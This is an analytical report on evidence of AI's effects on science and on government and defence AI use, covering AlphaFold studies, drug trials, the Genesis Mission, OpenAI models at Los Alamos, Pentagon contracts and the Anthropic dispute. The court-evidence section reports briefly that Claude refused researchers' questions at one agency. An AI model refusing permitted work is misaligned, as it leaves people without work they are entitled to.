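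### Scientists who built on AlphaFold

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2*, studied about 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. They used citations to identify scientists who had built on AlphaFold, and compared them with scientists doing ordinary structural biology. They also tracked scientists who built on other highly cited advances of the same period, some of which used AI.

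The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If adopters go from 4.0 papers a year to 4.4 while similar scientists go from 4.0 to 4.3, the estimated effect is 0.1 papers a year, or 2.5% of the starting level. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. To make this assumption more plausible, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on publication history, discipline, location and work on Covid-19.

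The largest effect was on laboratory work. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted new measured structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate than the comparison group, and the proteins tended to be less like those already known. The table gives the other main results from the full version of the report.

| Outcome, compared with ordinary structural biology | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
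| Number of papers published | – | +2.5% | +5.1% (weak evidence) |
| Citations from other papers | +28.9% | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Disease-related research | No clear change | +9.3% | +5.0% |
| Citations in clinical articles | About double | No clear change | No clear change |
| Citations in patents | +36.8% | +22.6% | +34.2% |

Scientists who built on the other advances often did about as well as those who built on AlphaFold, including on patents. AlphaFold therefore looks like one of the very good new methods that biology gets every few years, with a wider reach than most.

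Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, gives two reasons why the study found no large boost to innovation. Five years may be too short for new applications to appear, and AlphaFold handles only a small part of the work that leads to a drug or a designed protein.

The study's main weakness is that scientists chose whether to adopt the tool. Ambitious or well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first and would have published more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge this, and they found signs that the groups' paper counts were already following somewhat different trends. Citations are also a loose measure of use. About 681,000 papers cite AlphaFold directly or through a chain of other papers, but only about 41,000 cite one of its core papers directly. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of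 the methods and conclusions.

### The total number of structures barely moved

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) counts every structure that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, 61,638 in total, so its result does not depend on which laboratories adopted AI. The deposit rate after July 2021 was indistinguishable from the earlier rate, or perhaps slightly higher. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

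This is hard to reconcile with a 45% gain among adopters. If adopters had produced a quarter of all structures, a gain of that size would have raised the total by about 11%. One explanation is that the most productive groups adopted AlphaFold and were already growing at the expense of others. Hill and Stein cite separate research which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Adopters may also have produced too few structures to change the total much. The total also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without AlphaFold.

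Hill and Stein find that AlphaFold helps researchers measure protein structures, although biologists had some reason to expect fewer measurements, because a free prediction might replace an experiment that can cost $100,000. Nearly three-quarters of the structures in their sample came from X-ray crystallography, in which a researcher grows crystals of a protein, records how they scatter X-rays and works out the protein's shape from the results. Working out the shape is much easier with a similar structure as a starting point. Before AlphaFold, researchers used such a starting point about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, and more than half of the starting structures for these unusual proteins came from AlphaFold.

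The shortcut makes the analysis at the end of the process easier, but researchers still have to grow the crystals. That may be why it has not led to many more structures.

### Research on proteins that had no structure

Hill and Stein's second test concerns biologists who use structures rather than measure them. Of the roughly 570,000 proteins in SwissProt, a curated database, only about 8% had a measured structure when the predictions came out. AlphaFold gave scientists a great deal of new information about the rest but little about that 8%. Hill and Stein therefore compared how research on the two groups grew from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that report structures.

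Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. One example is biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted the structure of the protein Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody knew. Pauli's team used the prediction to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and then confirmed this with experiments.

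Solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as unsolved ones. Hill and Stein compare growth rates, which were similar for the two groups before 2021, so the starting gap alone does not explain the result.

A relative rise in research on unsolved proteins could mean that biologists switched from solved proteins without doing more research overall. Unsolved proteins receive fewer papers each but are far more numerous, so they account for roughly half of the research. Even if none of the increase came at the expense of solved proteins, total output would have risen by only about 6 to 14%.

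It is also unclear how much of the rise AlphaFold caused. A 35% increase means about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were extra, but only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited one of AlphaFold's core papers. Papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which supports a link. Still, most of the extra papers must have used AlphaFold without citing it or had another cause. Hill and Stein think many scientists who use AlphaFold don't cite it.

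DeepMind published no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, which allowed a separate test. Research on proteins just above that length grew much faster than research on those just below it. The estimate for 2024 ranges from a twofold to a 200-fold increase, so it supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

One of the first steps in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a protein. Using published test results from the public database ChEMBL, Hill and Stein found no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures in the three years after AlphaFold's release. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests private.

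Hill and Stein doubt that laboratories had already solved the structures of most proteins that make good drug targets, because a programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that companies will not invest in a protein until biologists know what it does and whether it matters in a disease. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the bottleneck has moved to another stage of research. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins and disease is growing, so the drug work may come later.

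### AI use across the sciences

Studies of AI in science as a whole report much larger gains for individuals. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that apply AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

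These ratios compare different people, so they do not show what would happen to a scientist who started using AI. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they compare scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists could still differ in funding, skill or ambition. In the AlphaFold study, papers linked to AlphaFold were 2.47 times as likely as others to be among the most cited tenth in their field, but after statistical adjustment their average citation impact relative to their field was only 3.9% higher. These are different measures, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust a raw threefold gap.

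The study also defines AI very broadly. The most common methods include principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, as well as neural networks and large language models. The result therefore provides little evidence about specialised systems as capable as AlphaFold.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI cover less ground. They converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar topics lie close together, and compared the spread of equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller, and they were more concentrated in over 70% of the more than 200 subfields examined. Papers that cited the same AI work also engaged less with one another. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

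The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, which would be surprising since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. The narrowing could become important if AI spreads to most research.

Hao and colleagues found that AI use clusters where data are plentiful, but AlphaFold seems to have drawn biologists towards neglected proteins, probably because its free database supplied information on proteins that had none. A specialised system may therefore broaden a field if it fills a gap in the data, and narrow it if scientists need abundant data before they can use it.

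Other large studies only partly agree. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) draws on records of 227 million works and reports that research using AI is more concentrated in a few topics, receives more citations and is more likely to be retracted. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI with greater novelty as well as more citations, though the benefit depends heavily on how scientists use it. Neither study can separate the effect of AI from the choices of the people who use it.

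Research on language models shows how misleading these designs can be. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Authors' output rose by 36 to 60%, depending on the archive, after the first paper in which a detector found signs of AI writing. But authors are more likely to trigger the detector when they are writing more papers, and simulations in which AI had no effect produced similar increases.

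### New materials that were not new

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials. GNoME may still be a good predictor of stability, but the number of predictions does not measure how many useful materials scientists have gained from it.

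In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray evidence and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own places in the crystal, but in the known compounds different elements share the same places at random. The automated analysis did not distinguish between these two arrangements.

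In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper by one of its doctoral students, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had reported that an AI tool raised the number of materials discovered at a large company by 44% and patent filings by 39%. For a while this seemed to give economists direct evidence that such tools speed up commercial research, but the figures are not a sound basis for any forecast.

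Before MIT's announcement, the paper was among the most striking evidence that AI speeds up research. Readers could not check it because the company was anonymous and its data were private. Hill and Stein's main sources are public databases, and the Innovation Growth Lab has published its code, so other economists can test their results.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had received full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs sells AI services to the drug industry, so it has little reason to understate the technology's success. It names rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, as the most advanced candidate.

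The best-known analysis of success rates dates from 2024. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, reports that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with 40 to 65% historically. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, IntuitionLabs reports a success rate of roughly 40%, about the same as the industry average. AI may therefore help chemists design molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but not yet help them choose the right protein to target.

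If these rates held, about a third of AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, compared with 16 to 26% of others. However, the phase 2 rate is based on few trials. Four successes in ten trials, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 74%. Companies also decide which drugs to describe as AI-discovered, and they may choose easier targets.

Several early drug candidates have failed. Exscientia's DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, did so in January 2020, but its developers had dropped it by January 2022. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 proved not effective enough in 2023, and Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in 2025 after two deaths that doctors linked to the treatment. Most experimental drugs fail, so these cases show only that AI has not removed the usual risks.

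The number of AI-discovered drug candidates is rising, but estimates differ. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* cites one count of 117 drugs from 63 companies and another of more than 173, up from about two dozen in late 2023. The gap probably reflects different definitions of an AI-discovered drug.

None of this is yet a test of AlphaFold 2, because a drug that had finished phase 2 by 2024 had probably left the design stage before its predictions came out. Trials and approval typically take about eight years, so a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction might not reach patients until the 2030s.

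### How large the effect is and how late it shows

AlphaFold 2's typical error in the 2020 blind test was about a third of its nearest rival's. The best estimates of its effect on research output are a 2.5% rise in papers per researcher, and an 11.5% rise in output in laboratories that used AlphaFold in their methods rather than only citing it as background. Under the weak-link formula, even an infinitely fast tool would have to take over about 2% and 10% of the work, respectively, to produce these gains. If all the research on a five-year path to transformative AI sped up by the same amounts, the path would shorten by about six weeks and six months.

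The number of papers published is an imperfect measure of research speed. A biologist who uses AlphaFold to tackle a harder protein may publish no more papers than before but learn more from each one, so the count could understate the gain. It could also overstate the gain if early adopters were more ambitious researchers to begin with.

The evidence also arrives late. Research on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease began to rise only around 2023, two years after the predictions were released. Laboratories can keep a deposited structure confidential for up to a year, and curators need time to sort the papers, so Hill and Stein's data stop in 2024. They published in April 2026, almost five years after the release, and their results largely miss any effect of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, which were already out by then.

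Forecasters who want an earlier signal could watch the binding tests in ChEMBL. A rise in tests on proteins that had no known structure before 2021 would show that AlphaFold's predictions had begun to affect drug research, years before any drug approval.

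## Official records of government and defence AI

Economists could measure AlphaFold's effect on research because its predictions, the papers that cite them and the archive of measured structures are all public. Outsiders studying government AI mostly have orders, press releases and interviews, and some documents made public through lawsuits. It matters who released each source and why, because a department asking Congress for money has different reasons to disclose information than one defending itself in court.

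### The Genesis Mission after a year

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI, on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), put the Department of Energy in charge. The department runs 17 national laboratories, including the three that look after US nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (2025) said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

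A doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. By the speed-up formula, AI would have to take over at least half of all research work to double the speed of research, even if AI did its share instantly. That is far more than AlphaFold 2 seems to have done in biology. Trump's order requires a yearly report on publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but it sets no baseline for confirming a doubling. The report goes to the President, and the order does not require the department to publish it.

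The department's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to give researchers access to federal supercomputers, datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The plan includes "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models trained for one field of science. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. Scientific American reports that seven of the 26 problems on the department's list concern nuclear weapons and national security.

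FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that, after several delays, the audience at a summer 2026 summit watched a pre-recorded video of the platform. Users pick a frontier model, generate an access key and start work without waiting for a purchase. Laboratory staff had spent months working on a single login for all partner institutions. These features could save scientists a lot of administrative time, but they are not a new AI capability, and a video is poor evidence of how well the platform works.

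The programme's budget figures are easy to confuse. The table separates them, and some of the sums may overlap.

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies |
| $2.5 billion | Industry's contribution in computing, model access and similar |
| $293 million | Research awards, of which the department had allocated $250 million by the summer |
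| $1.2 billion | White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, which both chambers of Congress rejected |
| About $468 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in a draft Senate committee bill |

The $250 million went to 278 teams. One nuclear energy project gets $60 million over three years. If the $250 million includes that award, the other 277 teams received an average of about $690,000. A typical award would not pay for training a biology model as large as Evo 2, although the teams also get computing time and access to companies' models.

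By November 2026 the programme had about 300 projects. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that its consortium of partner organisations had grown to around 70, from about 40 in July, and that teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for training AI. These figures measure inputs and are not evidence that scientists are making discoveries faster. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding", shortly before he left for a meeting in Congress. He had good reason to stress both the programme's progress and its lack of money, but Congress's rejection of the $1.2 billion request is on the public record.

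The most specific claimed result comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which connected Google's AlphaEvolve to its Frontier supercomputer to speed up scientific software. Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist there, told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that work that could take months or even years now took "something like days". His team rewarded AlphaEvolve for correct results and encouraged it to use mixed precision, which means calculating with fewer digits where the answer will still be accurate enough.

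This is one scientist's account of his own project, and he gave no figure for how much faster the improved software ran. Experts still have to test AI-written code before anyone uses it for science. Hernandez said people are becoming the bottleneck because AI produces ideas faster than they can check them. If checking takes a fifth of a year-long project, the project would still take more than ten weeks even if all the other work were cut to a few days.

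### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out OpenAI's plan to install o1, or another of its early reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that scientists at all three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) were to share. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the newer o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

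The laboratory's planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats work. The announcement included no results. Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI, which has a commercial interest as a supplier, visited that day and predicted that breakthroughs that once took years could happen in months.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* is the fullest outside account, based on the journalist Joshua Keating's visit to Los Alamos in January 2026. OpenAI staff had brought o3's weights there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Other scientists described using AI to suggest new compounds and materials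 to test. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, raised the possibility that AI could help design an explosive that does not go off when dropped.

None of the scientists gave Keating a measurement of the time they saved, and officials would not let him ask the model questions. The article discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI. Heavy demand is good evidence that scientists find o3 useful, but much weaker evidence of what they use it for, since a model that only wrote code would be popular in a laboratory whose computing director hopes to "get out of the code business". In a discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, under *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, one commenter argued that most of the relevant information must be classified, so readers should ask why officials chose to tell the public about the rest.

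Venado can run OpenAI's models, but it is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It has 2,560 chips that each include a graphics processor, which Nvidia rates at roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the processors would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in three months, whereas the largest published models took more than 10^25 to train.

Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects, so the laboratory plans two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's latest chips. Vox expected the machines in the summer of 2026, but in mid-July the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of US nuclear weapons, still described them as plans (NNSA, 2026).

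### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools, with uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. The details became public because the news site The Intercept sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted. These documents are more trustworthy than a press release because Pentagon officials did not pick them for publicity, although officials did decide what to redact. The documents set out what the companies agreed to do but don't show how well their tools work.

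All four contracts provide for the Pentagon and the company to share information with each other. One document covers OpenAI's work on a classified network, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A military version that refuses less often is not necessarily more capable than the public one.

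OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks around the start of March 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own security-cleared staff involved and does not supply models without safety training. OpenAI also ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions about people. The announcement came days after Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over similar limits, so OpenAI had reason to present its own terms as strict.

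In May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements that allow companies' models onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Private firms are also supplying the computers. In July, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos would run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres secure enough for intelligence work.

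Most military staff encounter AI through GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that offers several companies' models. In September 2026, an official speaking anonymously complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections more than weak models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox.

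The twelvefold gap is one official's estimate for unspecified tasks. In July, the GenAI.mil task force was also running Navy sessions that trained sailors to build AI agents, so the restrictions may vary between users. However, the official had little to gain from exaggerating, and the complaint went against the department's public enthusiasm for AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic produced the most detailed public evidence of how much the military relies on outside models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, insisted on the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to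 bar the company's products from military contracts.

Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that defines a supply chain risk more broadly and does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending its work with Anthropic. The company has challenged the appeals court's ruling, so the outcome could still change.

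The government had to support its case with evidence that an opponent could contest in court, which makes that evidence firmer than a remark at a conference. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved such problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment. The court still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The evidence suggests that agencies were running a company's model and needed the company's help to change how it behaved.

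On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". He also said that users of the Maven targeting system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael was responsible for the switch, so he had reason to call it a success, and he gave no test results. The users may also have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

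### Maven and the AI-flown F-16

The Pentagon has released performance figures for two systems built for military use. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. It is now a wider system, supplied by the software company Palantir, that combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A case study published that year by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology nevertheless found that the corps could match the pace of a 2003 Iraq war targeting unit known for its efficiency, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

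The two findings are compatible, because a system that makes many mistakes can still save a great deal of labour if people check its suggestions. The comparison with Iraq is rough, since the corps achieved its result in exercises rather than combat. Both findings also predate Maven's recent language models, which might have improved it considerably. No newer public accuracy figures seem to exist, so outsiders cannot follow Maven's progress as they can a weather model's.

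The other system is a set of programs that fly fighter aircraft. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a simulated contest in which a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The program was trained with reinforcement learning and, unlike a pilot, had perfect information about its opponent's position.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the programs to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The last flights included the first dogfights between an AI-flown aircraft and a crewed F-16, in which the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which side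 won.

The tests are solid evidence that a program can fly a fighter safely at close range, which was DARPA's stated purpose. They don't measure whether it fights better than a human. DARPA seeks publicity partly to attract engineers and show Congress results, but an exact record of wins and losses would help rivals. The public therefore learns only that such a system exists and roughly what it can do.

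Neither system could speed up AI research. They would matter to a forecast of transformative AI only if they gave a state a decisive military advantage, and the publicly available figures are far from showing that they do.

In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Reuters reported that November that they had built it from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta lets people download but whose terms forbid military use. They had then trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue, a very small amount of data for a language model.

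The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether the army used ChatBIT. ChatBIT's origins are more informative than its score. Researchers at one of the world's largest armies publicly reported building it on an American company's free model. China's army may also have better systems that it does not describe in papers.

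### What agencies do not have to disclose

Epoch AI's database has no category for military systems, and published government inventories do not make up for this omission. The White House budget office requires most US agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and the 2024 lists together had more than 1,700 entries. The office's rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. They also exclude AI in national security systems, which are computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding troops or operating weapons.

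The exemption depends on both which agency owns a system and how the agency uses it. The Department of Energy lists its civilian uses of AI but does not have to list the use of o3 for nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos. The lists contain no information on the army, so they cannot show whether veterans' hospitals use more AI than the army does.

Trump asked for separate rules for these systems in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which he signed on 5 June. He gave officials 90 days to write a policy on national security AI, including reporting requirements. The policy should match the civilian rules as far as appropriate, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the reports. Officials also had to produce a classified annex.

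The US government is also making some measurement of general-purpose models secret. Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

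Taking part is voluntary. A company can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The government will therefore have its own tracker of AI progress, which the public cannot see. It covers only hacking and related skills, so it would not measure a protein predictor or a chip-layout tool. Publishing the tests would let developers train on the answers and could show attackers which weaknesses matter most, but keeping them secret means outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or the tests are accurate.

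The process also depends on what companies choose to submit. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) argues that the framework misses models used only internally, because it centres on models intended for release. The institute estimates that these internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It has a motive to emphasise the gap because it wants the government to have more access to companies' models, but its reading of the order is reasonable. The provision for models in development may cover some internal models, but companies do not have to use it.

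### Buying frontier models and how long it takes

Every frontier language model that US agencies are documented as using came from a company. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3, Oak Ridge uses Google's AlphaEvolve, the Genesis platform offers a choice of commercial models, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model with competitors' models. Agencies commissioned some specialised systems, such as Maven and the F-16 programs, because no company was selling anything similar to the public.

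Under the White House's June memorandum, national security agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI by default, and may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Trump also told them to change their procurement to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. He had a reason to exaggerate the gap, since he blamed earlier administrations for slow adoption, but officials who deal with the technology also describe it.

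Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said at an industry event in 2026 that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for about 30 years. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Keating that the laboratory was "not in a leadership role here", for the first time on a really large scale. Williams's remark supported his case for faster purchasing, and NNSA had just approved its first commercial cloud for its classified data. Hagberg had less obvious reason to play down his own institution's role.

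The Pentagon's actions are stronger evidence than anyone's statements. The department relied on one company's model for important classified work, quarrelled with that company and then spent more than six months moving the work to other companies. If it had already had an equally good model of its own, ready for wide use, it would probably have switched to that. This does not rule out a secret model that only a few people are allowed to use.

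Los Alamos is the clearest example of the delay before agencies get a model. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, its weights reached the laboratory in May, and scientists were using it on a classified network by the end of August, about four months after its release. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by then. The lag for ChatBIT was about a year, from the release of the Llama models in 2023 to the paper in June 2024. These are only two cases, and newer classified cloud services may deliver updates faster.

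GenAI.mil suggests a second kind of delay, in which agencies can have current models but still be well behind the public in what they can do with them. ChatGPT and Grok had recently joined the platform when the anonymous official complained about it, so a shortage of good models was no longer the main problem. Staff were waiting for the software connections and permissions that make a model useful, which companies' ordinary customers already had.

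The classified testing process is the only documented way officials could get a model before the public does. They may receive it up to 30 days before a company's trusted partners do, though the company's own staff would have had it longer.

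## Whether a secret government system could be ahead of the public frontier

A government that buys companies' models could still keep a better one secret. Nobody outside can test a classified system, so outsiders have to look for signs of the chips, electricity, buildings, money and researchers it would need. A general model ahead of the best public ones would need an enormous training run, whereas a specialised system might need very little computing power. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe a different case, in which AI companies hold back their own strongest models for months before release.

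### What a national project would need

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run the US government could manage if it made AI a national project. They assumed that the project would have firm political support, pool private companies' chips and spend about $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, the share that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. They concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest known model in July 2025.

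Two calculations support the figure. In the first, Berg and Ho took three years of spending, set aside 20% for costs other than hardware, and assumed that computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales and the US share of the world's AI chips, which gives about 27 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Berg and Ho put this version at 3 × 10^29 operations, although 40% of peak speed would give nearer 2 × 10^29.

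The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government used emergency powers to put the project first in the queue. They also cautioned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available.

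Berg and Ho did not predict such a project or say how secret it would be. It would be extremely hard to hide, because the government would be taking chips from companies whose customers use them every day, and the yearly cost would be more than twice the US intelligence budget, about $106 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The government publishes that total but keeps most of the breakdown secret. Private spending has also raised the cost of catching up. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, well above the Apollo program's share.

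### What satellites and sales records reveal

Epoch AI looks for large data centres in news reports, building permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The project covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when Epoch announced it in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025). By 3 December 2026 the share had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

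Large sites are also slow to build. Those Epoch had tracked by late 2025 took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of power. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land, so outsiders would usually have a year or more to notice a gigawatt site before it trained anything. To finish a training run at a 7.4 GW site by the end of 2027, a government would need to have started building already or take over a site that is under construction.

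Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch says that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the world's AI compute, and that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch often does not know who is using the chips even at sites it has located.

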